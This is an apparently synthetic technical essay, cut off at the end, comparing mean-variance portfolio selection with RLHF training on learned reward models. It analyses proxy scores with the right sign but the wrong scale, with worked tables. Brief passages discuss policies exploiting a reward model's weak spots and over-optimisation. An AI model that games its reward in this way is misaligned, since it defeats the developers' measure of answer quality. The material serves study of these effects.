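# Optimising on scores with the right sign but the wrong size: mean-variance portfolios and reward models

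## Two optimisers that act on estimated scores

Mean-variance portfolio selection divides money among assets. An investor forecasts each asset's return, estimates how the returns vary together, and computes the mix with the best balance of forecast return and risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model. A developer trains a second model to score answers roughly as people would, then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers while keeping it similar to the original.

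The two methods share a weakness because both maximise an estimate of what somebody wants. The true score is what the person wants (an asset's actual expected return, or the actual quality of an answer), and the proxy score is the estimate of it (the investor's forecast, or the scoring model's output). A proxy score can have the right sign but the wrong size. A forecast of 12% for an asset whose true expected return is 4% correctly favours buying the asset, but favours buying far too much of it.

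### Choosing a portfolio

The portfolio problem goes back to Harry Markowitz. His *Portfolio Selection* (1952) split an investor's work into two stages, forming beliefs about securities and choosing a portfolio based on them, and dealt only with the second. Markowitz rejected the simplest rule for choosing, which is to maximise expected return, because under that rule a diversified portfolio is never better than putting all the money into the security with the highest forecast return. His replacement treats expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. A portfolio's variance depends on how its securities move together as well as on how much each one moves, which is why, in his example, sixty railway shares make a poorly diversified portfolio.

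In modern notation, μ is the list of expected returns on the risky assets, in excess of what riskless cash pays. The covariance matrix Σ holds each asset's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair off it. The weights w are the fractions of wealth in each asset. The portfolio then has expected excess return w′μ and variance w′Σw, and the investor maximises

w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw,

where γ is risk aversion, the price the investor puts on variance. Whatever is not in risky assets sits in cash, and a negative cash holding is a loan. A weight on a risky asset can be negative too. That is a short position: the investor borrows the asset and sells it, and, as *Introduction to Portfolio Theory* explains, gains if the price drops and loses if it rises.

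Setting the derivative to zero gives μ = γΣw, and so

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ,

the form in which *Asset Returns, Portfolio Choice, and Proportional Wealth Taxation* (2026) states the solution. (Some writers leave out the ½ in the objective, which turns 1/γ into 1/(2γ).) Markowitz's own paper contains no such formula. It excludes short sales and works out the cases of three and four securities by geometry.

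With a single risky asset of variance σ², the solution simplifies to μ/(γσ²). The position is proportional to the forecast μ, so an investor whose forecast is three times too high takes a position three times too large.

Suppose a share fund A has an expected excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, a bond fund B has 2% and 10%, and the two are uncorrelated. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so Σ⁻¹μ is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5 for A and 0.02/0.01 = 2 for B. An investor with γ = 5 divides both by five, putting 30% of wealth in A, 40% in B and 30% in cash. B gets more money than A despite its lower expected return because its variance is only a quarter of A's.

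The result is usually judged by its Sharpe ratio, which CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* defines as return above the riskless rate divided by standard deviation. The ratio penalises upside and downside surprises equally. Fund A alone has a ratio of 0.30 and fund B 0.20. The mix has an expected excess return of 2.6% and a standard deviation of 7.2%, for a ratio of 0.36. No combination of the two has a higher ratio. The choice of γ does not affect the ratio, because a bolder investor holds the same risky mix in a larger amount. *Post-Screening Portfolio Selection* (2026) shows that all portfolios proportional to Σ⁻¹μ reach the same maximum, √(μ′Σ⁻¹μ), whatever return the investor aims for. In the example, that maximum is √(0.06 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 2) = √0.13 ≈ 0.36.

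Markowitz called a combination of return and variance efficient if no attainable portfolio offers more return for the same variance or less variance for the same return. The efficient frontier is the set of all efficient combinations. With cash available, the frontier is a straight line. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) gives the standard description, in which every portfolio on the line combines cash with one particular risky portfolio, the tangency portfolio, and the slope of the line is the Sharpe ratio.

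Many investors cannot hold cash or borrow, and must make the risky weights sum to one. The solution then gains a term:

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹(μ + ν1), with ν = (γ − 1′Σ⁻¹μ) / (1′Σ⁻¹1).

Here 1 is a list of ones, and ν is a single number added to every forecast so that the weights sum to 100%. In the example, the formula gives a weight of 0.2 + 0.8/γ in A and the rest in B. The table compares the two versions, with all returns in excess of the riskless rate.

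| γ | With cash: A / B / cash | Return | Standard deviation | No cash: A / B | Return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% / 20% / 65% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 28% / 72% | 3.1% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 30% / 40% / 30% | 2.6% | 7.2% | 36% / 64% | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| 3.5 | 43% / 57% / 0% | 3.7% | 10.3% | 43% / 57% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 75% / 100% / −75% | 6.5% | 18.0% | 60% / 40% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
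| 1 | 150% / 200% / −250% | 13.0% | 36.1% | 100% / 0% | 6.0% | 20.0% |

Without cash, the frontier is a curve. It starts at the minimum-variance portfolio (20% in A, 80% in B, standard deviation 8.9%) and touches the straight line at γ = 3.5, where an investor who can hold cash would hold none. As γ falls further, the curve drops below the line, and at γ = 1 the portfolio's Sharpe ratio is down to 0.30.

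The two versions also use the forecasts differently. If every forecast rises by one percentage point, the investor without cash changes nothing, because ν falls by one point and only the differences between forecasts matter. The investor with cash buys more of both funds, because the level of each forecast matters too. The investor without cash may also short a fund that has a good forecast. At γ = 0.5 the formula puts 180% in A and shorts B by 80%, although B has a positive expected excess return, because selling B is the only way to pay for more of A.

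### Training a policy on a reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a rule for choosing outputs a policy, written π(y|x). To improve a policy by trial and error, they need a reward, which is a number that measures how good each output was. A game of Go provides a reward when it ends, but most language tasks don't. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this missing reward as the central difficulty. Developers have to learn a reward from human data because qualities such as helpfulness are hard to write down as a formula.

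Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard procedure. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of rankings that dates, as it happens, from the same year as Markowitz's paper. It gives each answer a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depend on the gap:

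P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ is the logistic function, not a standard deviation. When the gap is zero, choices split evenly between the two answers. The better answer gets 73% of choices when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2.

The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The developer fits it by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the answer the annotator chose and y₋ is the one they rejected. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower, so the fitting adjusts the network most in response to pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

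The formula uses only the gap between two rewards, so adding a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the rewards of all its answers leaves the fit unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe the reward as identifiable only up to a shift for each prompt. Scores of 7 and 6 for two answers to the same prompt mean the same as scores of 1 and 0, and a 7 on one prompt need not be better than a 3 on another. Zero has no meaning until someone chooses a baseline. Comparisons can determine the size of the gaps, at least if people choose as Bradley and Terry assumed. Doubling all rewards would change a predicted 73% chance that one answer is preferred to 88%, and enough comparisons would reveal the error.

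With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy. The starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the goal is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. For one prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

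The best policy has a closed form, and a few lines are enough to derive it. For one prompt, write the objective as a sum over answers of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. Define Z as the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define a new policy

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z turns the objective into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at π = π_r. The optimum is therefore π_r, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies exp(r/β) and Z by the same factor and leaves π_r unchanged, so the arbitrary shift in the reward model is harmless at this stage.

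Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (reference policy) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 | 0.92 |
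| near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Developers can't compute Z for a real model because there are too many possible answers. Instead, they move the model toward π_r by taking gradient steps on sampled answers, and in practice they get only part of the way.

Another method, best-of-n sampling, needs no further training of the policy. The developer draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, best-of-2 returns answer 3 if at least one draw produces it. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the expected reward is 1.11. With four draws, the probability of answer 3 rises to 59% and the expected reward to 1.53, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.56. Raising n has roughly the same effect as lowering β, but requires generating more answers.

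### An estimated gain against a penalty

Both problems subtract a penalty from an estimated gain. The investor penalises variance with weight γ, and the developer penalises distance from the reference policy with weight β. Varying the weight traces a curve in each problem. The penalties also have a similar mathematical form, since variance is quadratic and KL divergence is approximately quadratic for small moves. Low risk aversion, a small β and a large n all amount to strong optimisation pressure, meaning that the optimiser follows the proxy score more closely and the penalty restrains it less. Along either curve, more pressure never lowers the expected proxy score.

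The tables above treat the scores as true, but in practice everyone has to optimise on estimates. In *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024) report that some critics call mean-variance optimisation a way of maximising estimation error. Boyd and colleagues agree that this is a problem for naive uses, such as plugging in average returns from a recent window, but hold that standard safeguards deal with it.

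The textbook chapter *Mean–Variance Portfolio (MVP)* backtests portfolios at several levels of risk aversion, with no cash or short positions allowed. The portfolio with the lowest risk aversion, 1, should have earned the most. It returned 112% a year with a volatility of 43%, while the portfolio with risk aversion 64 returned 116% with a volatility of 32%. Equal weights, which use no forecasts, returned 115%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from one backtest in an extraordinary market, but following the forecasts more closely brought more risk and no more return.

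We can't tell from the backtest whether the forecasts favoured the wrong assets or favoured the right ones by too much. The difference matters because an investor or a developer can often be fairly confident about a score's sign but have very little idea of its size. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Is Causality Necessary for Efficient Portfolios?*, argues that in practice portfolios lose efficiency more often because forecasts have the wrong magnitude than because they have the wrong sign. If that is so, and if something similar holds for reward models, it is important to know how much of the optimiser's expected benefit remains when the estimates have the right sign but the wrong size.

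## Right sign, right order and right size: three different claims about a score

Suppose we have a set of items, such as assets or answers to a prompt. Each item has a true score t and a proxy score s, and we fix a baseline b, such as zero.

- The proxy is sign-correct if, for every item, s lies on the same side of b as t.
- The proxy is order-correct if, for every pair of items, the one with the higher t also has the higher s.
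- The proxy is calibrated if, for every value that s takes, the items with that proxy score have an average true score equal to it.

A proxy with the right sign or the right order but the wrong size is mis-scaled. The table gives four assets' true expected excess returns and four sets of forecasts of those returns.

| | True | Shifted | Swapped | Tripled | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset A | 4% | 9% | 2% | 12% | 1.5% |
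| Asset B | 2% | 7% | 4% | 6% | −0.5% |
| Asset C | −1% | 4% | −3% | −3% | 1.5% |
| Asset D | −3% | 2% | −1% | −9% | −0.5% |
| Signs right (baseline 0) | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Calibrated | | no | no | no | yes |

The shifted forecasts rank all four assets correctly but get two signs wrong. The swapped forecasts get every sign right but wrongly put B above A and D above C. Correct order and correct signs therefore don't imply each other. The tripled forecasts get both right but are three times too large.

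Calibration doesn't guarantee the right sign or the right order either. The pooled forecasts come from someone who can't tell A from C, or B from D, and so gives both assets in each pair their average. Two of the signs are wrong, but the forecasts are neither too big nor too small on average. A useless forecast of 0.5% for all four assets would also be calibrated.

A score's sign is its order relative to an extra item with a score of zero. If we add cash to the list as that item, forecasts that rank all five items correctly must also have the right signs. Forecasts with the right sign relative to every baseline must equal the true scores, because a baseline could fall in any gap between s and t.

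### Sign relative to what?

For an investor who can hold cash and borrow, the baseline is the riskless rate, or zero if returns are measured in excess of that rate. Suppose cash pays 4%, an asset's true expected return is 3% and the forecast is 5%. The forecast correctly predicts a gain, but it is above the baseline while the true expected return is below it, so the investor would do better in cash.

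A fully invested portfolio has no such baseline, because it depends only on the differences between forecasts. The shifted forecasts in the table have two wrong signs but lead to exactly the same portfolio as the true returns. Forecasts with the right signs can still lead to a portfolio with a negative expected excess return. In the earlier example, the two uncorrelated funds have true expected excess returns of 6% for A and 2% for B. Swapping the forecasts keeps both signs right but changes the weight on A to 0.2 − 0.8/γ. At γ = 1, the investor shorts A by 60% and puts 160% in B. The expected excess return is then 1.6 × 2% − 0.6 × 6% = −0.4%, with a standard deviation of 20%.

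This example is a problem for a lemma in Rodriguez Dominguez about fully invested portfolios. The lemma requires that the sum over assets of forecast times true return be positive. From this, the proof infers that the realised expected return is positive at every level of risk aversion. The swapped forecasts meet the condition because all the forecasts and true returns are positive, yet the portfolio loses money.

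For a language model in training, the baseline is an average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case, where training on one answer has no side effects on others, an answer's logit (the number that the model exponentiates to get a probability) changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward of the current policy).

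Training pushes an answer up if its reward is above the policy's average and down if it is below. At the start, that average is the reference policy's. A proxy reward is therefore sign-correct if the answers above the average true reward are the same ones that are above the average proxy reward. In practice, developers estimate the average from a sample. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, GRPO, which draws a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

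The baseline is the policy's average reward, so it rises as training succeeds. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy averages 0.70, so answer 2, with a reward of 1, starts above the baseline. Its probability rises from 30% to 32% as β falls to 2, then drops once the average has passed 1. Now suppose the reward model gives answer 2 a reward of 1.9. All the signs are still right under the reference policy. But under the policy that the true rewards produce at β = 1, answer 2 is below the average true reward (1 against 1.35) and above the average proxy reward (1.9 against 1.61), so the error in size now produces the wrong sign.

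### Measuring forecasts

The hit rate, or directional accuracy, is the share of forecasts with the same sign as the return that followed. That return is the true score plus a lot of luck. Fund A has an expected excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, so if its returns are normally distributed, it beats cash in 62% of years. Someone who knew its expected return exactly would therefore have a hit rate of 62%.

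Published hit rates are in this region or lower. Hämäläinen (2015), in *Portfolio selection under directional return predictability*, cites studies with 55% to 65% for monthly stock returns, 52% to 59% for weekly index returns and just over 52% for daily stock returns. A hit rate also needs a comparison. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, investigated a fine-tuned version of TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, that had seemed to be right about 80% of the time. In a larger test on stocks absent from its training data, it called the direction over 128 trading days correctly 62.6% of the time. A rule that always predicts a rise managed 70.4%. (The data cover only companies still in the index today, which flatters the rule.)

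To measure order, analysts use the information coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and subsequent returns, usually across assets. Some compute it from ranks. Adding a constant to all forecasts or multiplying them by a positive number leaves it unchanged, so it can't detect a common error in size. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, give a formula that links it to the hit rate. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r, then

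hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.10 gives a hit rate of 53%, and a hit rate of 55% requires a correlation of 0.16.

Size affects the out-of-sample R², which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's squared error to that of a simple benchmark. A positive R² means the forecast has a smaller squared error than the benchmark. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) uses the historical mean return as the benchmark, while *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) uses zero, because historical means are noisy for individual stocks.

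Forecasters often find a respectable hit rate together with an R² near or below zero. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, explains why. Split each return into a sign and a magnitude, and assume that the forecaster gets the sign right with probability p whatever the magnitude turns out to be. The forecast with the lowest squared error is then the predicted sign times (2p − 1) times the expected magnitude. At a hit rate of 55%, the best forecast is only a tenth of the expected move. Its R² against a benchmark of zero is

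R² = κ(2p − 1)²,

where κ is the squared average magnitude divided by the average squared magnitude, after adjusting for changes in volatility. For normally distributed returns κ is about 0.64. Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index, whose returns have more extreme values.

With the S&P figure, a hit rate of 55% corresponds to an R² of 0.55%, and 60% to 2.2%. Even a forecaster who got every sign right would reach only 55%, because the magnitudes would still be uncertain. These values assume forecasts of the best size. If the forecasts are c times that size, R² is multiplied by 2c − c², which is zero at c = 2 and negative beyond that, whatever the hit rate. With a hit rate of 55%, tripling the forecasts gives an R² of −1.65%. Predicting a full-sized move every time, at the same hit rate, makes the forecasts ten times the best size and gives an R² of −44%.

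Zhang checked the formula by simulation, attaching artificial sign forecasts of known accuracy to the history of both indices. R² was sometimes negative at modest hit rates, mostly for forecasts with a badly chosen size, but sometimes for well-sized forecasts whose correct calls happened to fall in quiet periods. R² values for forecasts that were deliberately larger when they were right were far above the curve.

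The independence assumption therefore matters, and it may not hold. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) reports its most robust out-of-sample results from models that link the sign of a return to its magnitude. In the joint normal model of Pfeffer and colleagues, sign predictions are more often correct on large moves, and a hit rate of 55% is compatible with an R² of 2.4%, about four times Zhang's figure for normal returns. Both R² values are still small, so a poor R² is only weak evidence that a model predicts signs badly.

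Pfeffer and colleagues simulate a forecast equal to a tenth of the actual return plus noise half as volatile as returns. It gets the sign right 56% of the time, but its expected squared error is 6% higher than that of always forecasting zero, because the forecast is 2.6 times too large. Dividing it by 2.6 would change no sign and would raise R² from −6% to 3.8%.

### Measuring reward models

Nobody observes the true reward of an answer, so developers test reward models on recorded human choices between answers. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the answer people preferred higher than the other. Where answers are either right or wrong, developers can use the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 50% on average on both measures.

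These measure order, a property that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls order consistency. The paper's definition covers every pair of prompt-and-answer combinations, including answers to different prompts. A proxy reward meets it exactly when it is a strictly increasing function of the true reward.

As with hit rates, a simple rule can do surprisingly well. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (2024) tested reward models against human preferences between chatbot answers. On hard prompts, the best reward model agreed with people 66.6% of the time. A rule based on verbosity scored 59.8%, ahead of five of the trained reward models, although it did worse than guessing at picking out correct answers. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. *V₀* (2026), which covers models that predict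 whether a policy will solve a problem, describes a predictor whose output depends only on how strong each version of a policy is. It would do well on pairs that compare two versions on the same problem, but its AUC would be 0.5 on problems given to a single version.

Doubling every reward changes the expected calibration error but not accuracy or AUC. To calculate this error, the developer uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between each pair's scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then groups the test pairs by that probability and compares each group's average prediction with how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer. The error is the average absolute difference, weighted by group size.

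All of these measures are averages over a test set, while the definitions of sign-correct and order-correct cover every item. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 answers perfectly, except that it gives the worst one the highest score. It gets only 999 of 499,500 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 99.8%, but anyone who picks the top-scoring answer gets the worst one. Shang and colleagues object to pairwise accuracy because it counts all ranking errors equally, even though an error on an answer that the policy almost never gives has a negligible effect on training.

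LMArena trained the same language model separately with each of nine reward models and had people vote on the results. Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Nine is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if training exploits a reward model's weak spots.

### The argument for trusting the sign

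The case for optimising a score of the right sign and unknown size has four steps:

1. The score has the right sign.
2. If the sign is right, each step the optimiser takes is an improvement.
3. A wrong size changes only how fast the optimiser moves or where it stops.
4. So the score is safe to optimise.

The argument is attractive because it works in the simplest case. An investor who holds only cash and buys a small amount w of one asset gains wμ in expected return and incurs a risk penalty of (γ/2)w²σ². If μ is positive, the gain exceeds the penalty for a small enough w, so the first purchase helps even if the investor's estimate of μ is far off.

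In finance, Hämäläinen comes close to the first claim, that a score has the right sign. Hämäläinen says that investors typically have views about direction rather than expected returns, as analysts' buy and sell recommendations show, and that research has found directions to be somewhat predictable. Hämäläinen builds a mean-variance method on such views. The method does not assume that every sign is right, because it takes the accuracy of each view as an input, which Hämäläinen warns should be estimated carefully.

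Rodriguez Dominguez comes close to the second and third steps by claiming that optimisation stays well behaved as long as forecasts are aligned with true returns, and that calibration determines the investor's position on the frontier. The same paper limits both claims with a theorem that right signs do not guarantee efficiency and a lemma that exempts only forecasts that are wrong by one common factor. Wuebben (2026), in *Beyond De Prado and Cotton*, supports the third step for that case, treating Markowitz's solution as a ray on which all positive multiples of a portfolio are equivalent for most purposes. The multiple must be positive, but Wuebben's measure of directional error squares the cosine, so it gives a portfolio and its exact opposite the same value. One method that looked accurate by this measure had negative out-of-sample Sharpe ratios half the time.

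For language models, Rad and colleagues support the second and third steps. They study a checker that sometimes makes mistakes when marking answers right or wrong. J is the share of good answers it passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. In their theoretical model, training eliminates bad answers whenever J is positive, and a smaller positive J only slows this down. A checker that passes 70% of correct programs and 40% of faulty ones would eventually produce the same policy as a perfect one. They also trained a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards and found the predicted switch from learning to unlearning as J crossed zero. But their theoretical model uses one error rate for all bad answers, so it doesn't cover cases where some kind of bad answer always passes.

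Sun and colleagues defend a version of the third step that is about order instead of sign. They argue that any increasing transformation of the true reward is good enough for optimisation, and give methods that select among sampled answers as one setting where this holds. Best-of-n sampling is such a method, since it uses only the ranking of the answers. The KL-penalised policy, however, also depends on the size of the rewards.

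None of these authors draws a conclusion as broad as step 4. Step 2 also requires the sign to be right for the particular assets or answers that the optimiser moves towards, and the evidence doesn't establish this. Hit rates and J are averages, and alignment is a single number for a whole list of forecasts, so each can be positive while some items have the wrong sign.

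## When every score is wrong by the same factor

The third step of that argument was that a wrong size changes only how fast the optimiser moves or where it stops. This is exactly true when every proxy score is the true score multiplied by the same positive number, a. For an investor, a is 3 if every forecast is three times the true value, and 0.5 if every forecast is half the true value.

### The frontier stays where it is

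An investor who forecasts aμ instead of μ maximises aμ′w − (γ/2)w′Σw. Dividing this by a doesn't change which w is best, and leaves

μ′w − (γ/2a)w′Σw,

which is the problem of an investor with correct forecasts and risk aversion γ/a. Overestimating every return therefore has the same effect as being bolder. The efficient frontier contains the solutions for all levels of risk aversion, so it is the same for both investors. Limits on the weights, such as a ban on short sales, make no difference to the argument.

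Adding a constant b to every forecast doesn't change a fully invested portfolio, as we saw earlier, so forecasts of aμ + b leave the frontier of fully invested portfolios unchanged too. In the earlier example, funds A and B have true expected excess returns of 6% and 2%. An investor with γ = 5 who forecasts 18% and 8% (2.5 times the truth plus three points) puts 60% in A and 40% in B, as a correctly informed investor with γ = 2 would.

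With cash available, the constant does matter. Adding three points to both true returns raises the ratio of B to A from 1.33 to 2.22 and lowers the Sharpe ratio from 0.361 to 0.349. Multiplying both returns by a common factor leaves the Sharpe ratio at 0.361, because this changes only the leverage, which the ratio does not depend on. Sentana (2004), in *Least Squares Predictions and Mean-Variance Analysis*, calls this a convenient property, but it also means an investor can't judge from a good Sharpe ratio whether the forecasts are the right size.

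The equivalence fails if the objective contains a third term that doesn't grow with the forecasts. Suppose buying an asset costs 2% and its true expected excess return is 1%. A forecast of 3% has the right sign, but an investor who buys on the strength of it loses money on average.

### What the wrong position costs

If risk aversion stays fixed, the common factor moves the investor to a different point on the frontier. With cash available, the position is a times the optimal one, w* = Σ⁻¹μ/γ. Write S² for μ′Σ⁻¹μ, the square of the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. The true expected return is aμ′w* = aS²/γ, and the risk penalty is (γ/2)a²w*′Σw* = a²S²/(2γ). The investor's utility is the difference:

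(S²/2γ)(2a − a²).

Utility is highest at a = 1, where it equals S²/(2γ), so the investor gets a fraction 2a − a² of the best attainable utility. The table shows this for the two funds with γ = 5. Returns in the table are true expected returns in excess of the riskless rate.

| a | A / B / cash | Return | Standard deviation | Utility | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% / 20% / 65% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 0.98% | 75% |
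| 1 | 30% / 40% / 30% | 2.6% | 7.2% | 1.30% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 45% / 60% / −5% | 3.9% | 10.8% | 0.98% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% / 80% / −40% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% / 120% / −110% | 7.8% | 21.6% | −3.90% | −300% |

The share equals 1 − (1 − a)², so being 50% too low costs as much as being 50% too high. But a can't go below zero while the signs are right, and it can be arbitrarily large. Forecasts that are too small leave the investor no worse off than in cash. Forecasts more than twice the right size leave the investor worse off than in cash. (A fully invested portfolio obeys the same rule if we measure the gain over the minimum-variance portfolio instead of over cash.)

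Rodriguez Dominguez proves that right signs do not guarantee efficiency by shrinking every position by a factor ε between 0 and 1 and concluding that utility must fall. "Efficiency" here refers to utility, since the shrunken portfolio is still on the frontier. The conclusion also requires the original positions to be no larger than optimal. If they were twice the optimal size, halving them would raise utility from zero to its maximum. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that some inefficient forecasts with the right signs exist.

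### Over-betting

The investor with a = 3 still has an expected excess return of 7.8%, and their utility is negative because they dislike risk. But for someone who reinvests everything, positions that are too large can destroy wealth. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) contrasts Markowitz's theory, where over-betting merely adds risk, with the Kelly criterion, which sets the stake to make wealth grow fastest in the long run.

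The Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For small x, log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so the growth rate is approximately the mean return minus half the variance, as *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) explains. This is the mean-variance objective with γ = 1. The 2a − a² rule therefore applies, and a bet of twice the optimal size earns no growth.

The Kelly stake on an even-money bet, as a share of wealth, is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If the bet wins 52% of the time, a gambler who knows this stakes 4%. A second gambler, who thinks the chance of winning is 54%, stakes 8%, and a third, who thinks it is 56%, stakes 12%. All three are right that the bet is favourable. The exact logarithmic growth rate is 0.08% per bet for the first gambler, almost exactly zero for the second and −0.24% for the third. After 1,000 bets, the first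 typically has 2.2 times the original wealth, the second about the original amount and the third 9% of it.

*The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount because the gambler may have overestimated the edge. Staking half the Kelly amount turns a into a/2. The gambler then gets three quarters of the maximum growth whether the estimated edge was right or three times too large, and loses wealth only if it was more than four times too large.

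The approximation works only when returns are small relative to wealth. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives an example with widely varying returns in which the stake calculated from the approximation produces the lowest growth rate instead of the highest.

### The same factor in a reward model

For a policy, suppose the reward model gives ar(x, y) + b(x) instead of the true reward r(x, y). With penalty β, the best policy is proportional to

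π_ref(y|x) × exp(ar(x, y)/β) × exp(b(x)/β).

The last term is the usual harmless shift for each prompt, and ar/β equals r/(β/a), so the policy is the one the true reward would give with penalty β/a. Tripling all rewards, for example, has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence and points out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

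In the earlier example with three answers and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a developer who sets β = 1 wants a policy with a KL divergence of 0.32. If the reward model doubles every reward, the developer gets the β = 0.5 policy, with a KL divergence of 0.92. As with the investor, we can measure the result as a share of the best attainable gain in "true reward minus β × KL" over the reference policy. The share is 75% at a = 0.5, 82% at a = 1.5, 45% at a = 2 and −22% at a = 3. For small moves, this is close to the investor's 2a − a². For large moves, the loss is smaller than that formula gives, because the policy can't give the best answer more than 100% of the time, and the share never falls below −95% however large a becomes.

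The expected true reward rises from 1.35 at a = 1 to 1.76 at a = 2 and 1.92 at a = 3. Inflating every score by the same factor therefore can't cause over-optimisation by itself, but it weakens the KL penalty's protection against other errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the kind of outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Inflated scores let the policy move further from those outputs than the developer intended.

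This error is easy to correct in practice. A developer who adjusts β until the KL divergence looks right unknowingly compensates for the factor a, and so does an investor who scales a portfolio to a target volatility.

### When the factor differs between prompts

A reward model may also scale rewards up on some prompts and down on others, so that a depends on the prompt x. The policy for each prompt is then still optimal for a penalty of β/a(x), but the developer wanted the same penalty, β, on every prompt. At the optimum for the true reward, the last unit of KL divergence adds the same amount of reward, β, on every prompt. When a varies, it adds less than β on prompts where the scores are scaled up and more than β where they are scaled down.

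Suppose two prompts each have the three answers above, and β = 1. The reward model doubles all scores on one prompt and halves them on the other. The average true reward is then 1.40, and the average KL divergence is 0.50. If the KL divergence were 0.50 on each prompt, the average true reward would be 1.51. The reference policy's average is 0.70, so the uneven split loses about 14% of the gain that an even split would give.

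Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem, because a positive factor preserves the order of the answers to each prompt.

An investor has the same problem if the factor varies over time. Suppose fund A's true expected excess return is always 6%, but the forecast is 12% one year and 3% the next. With γ = 5, the investor holds 60% in the fund the first year and 15% the second, instead of 30% in both. Each year's portfolio is on that year's frontier, but the Sharpe ratio over both years is 0.25 instead of 0.30.

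Sentana shows that trading on correct forecasts doesn't necessarily give the best long-run Sharpe ratio. If signals are normally distributed and the asset's volatility is constant, a manager who wants the highest long-run ratio should make positions less sensitive to the signals than the forecasts are. For an asset with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, positions should be 17% less sensitive. The adjustment is needed because changes in the portfolio's expected return also count as risk in the long-run ratio.

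### Scores with too little spread

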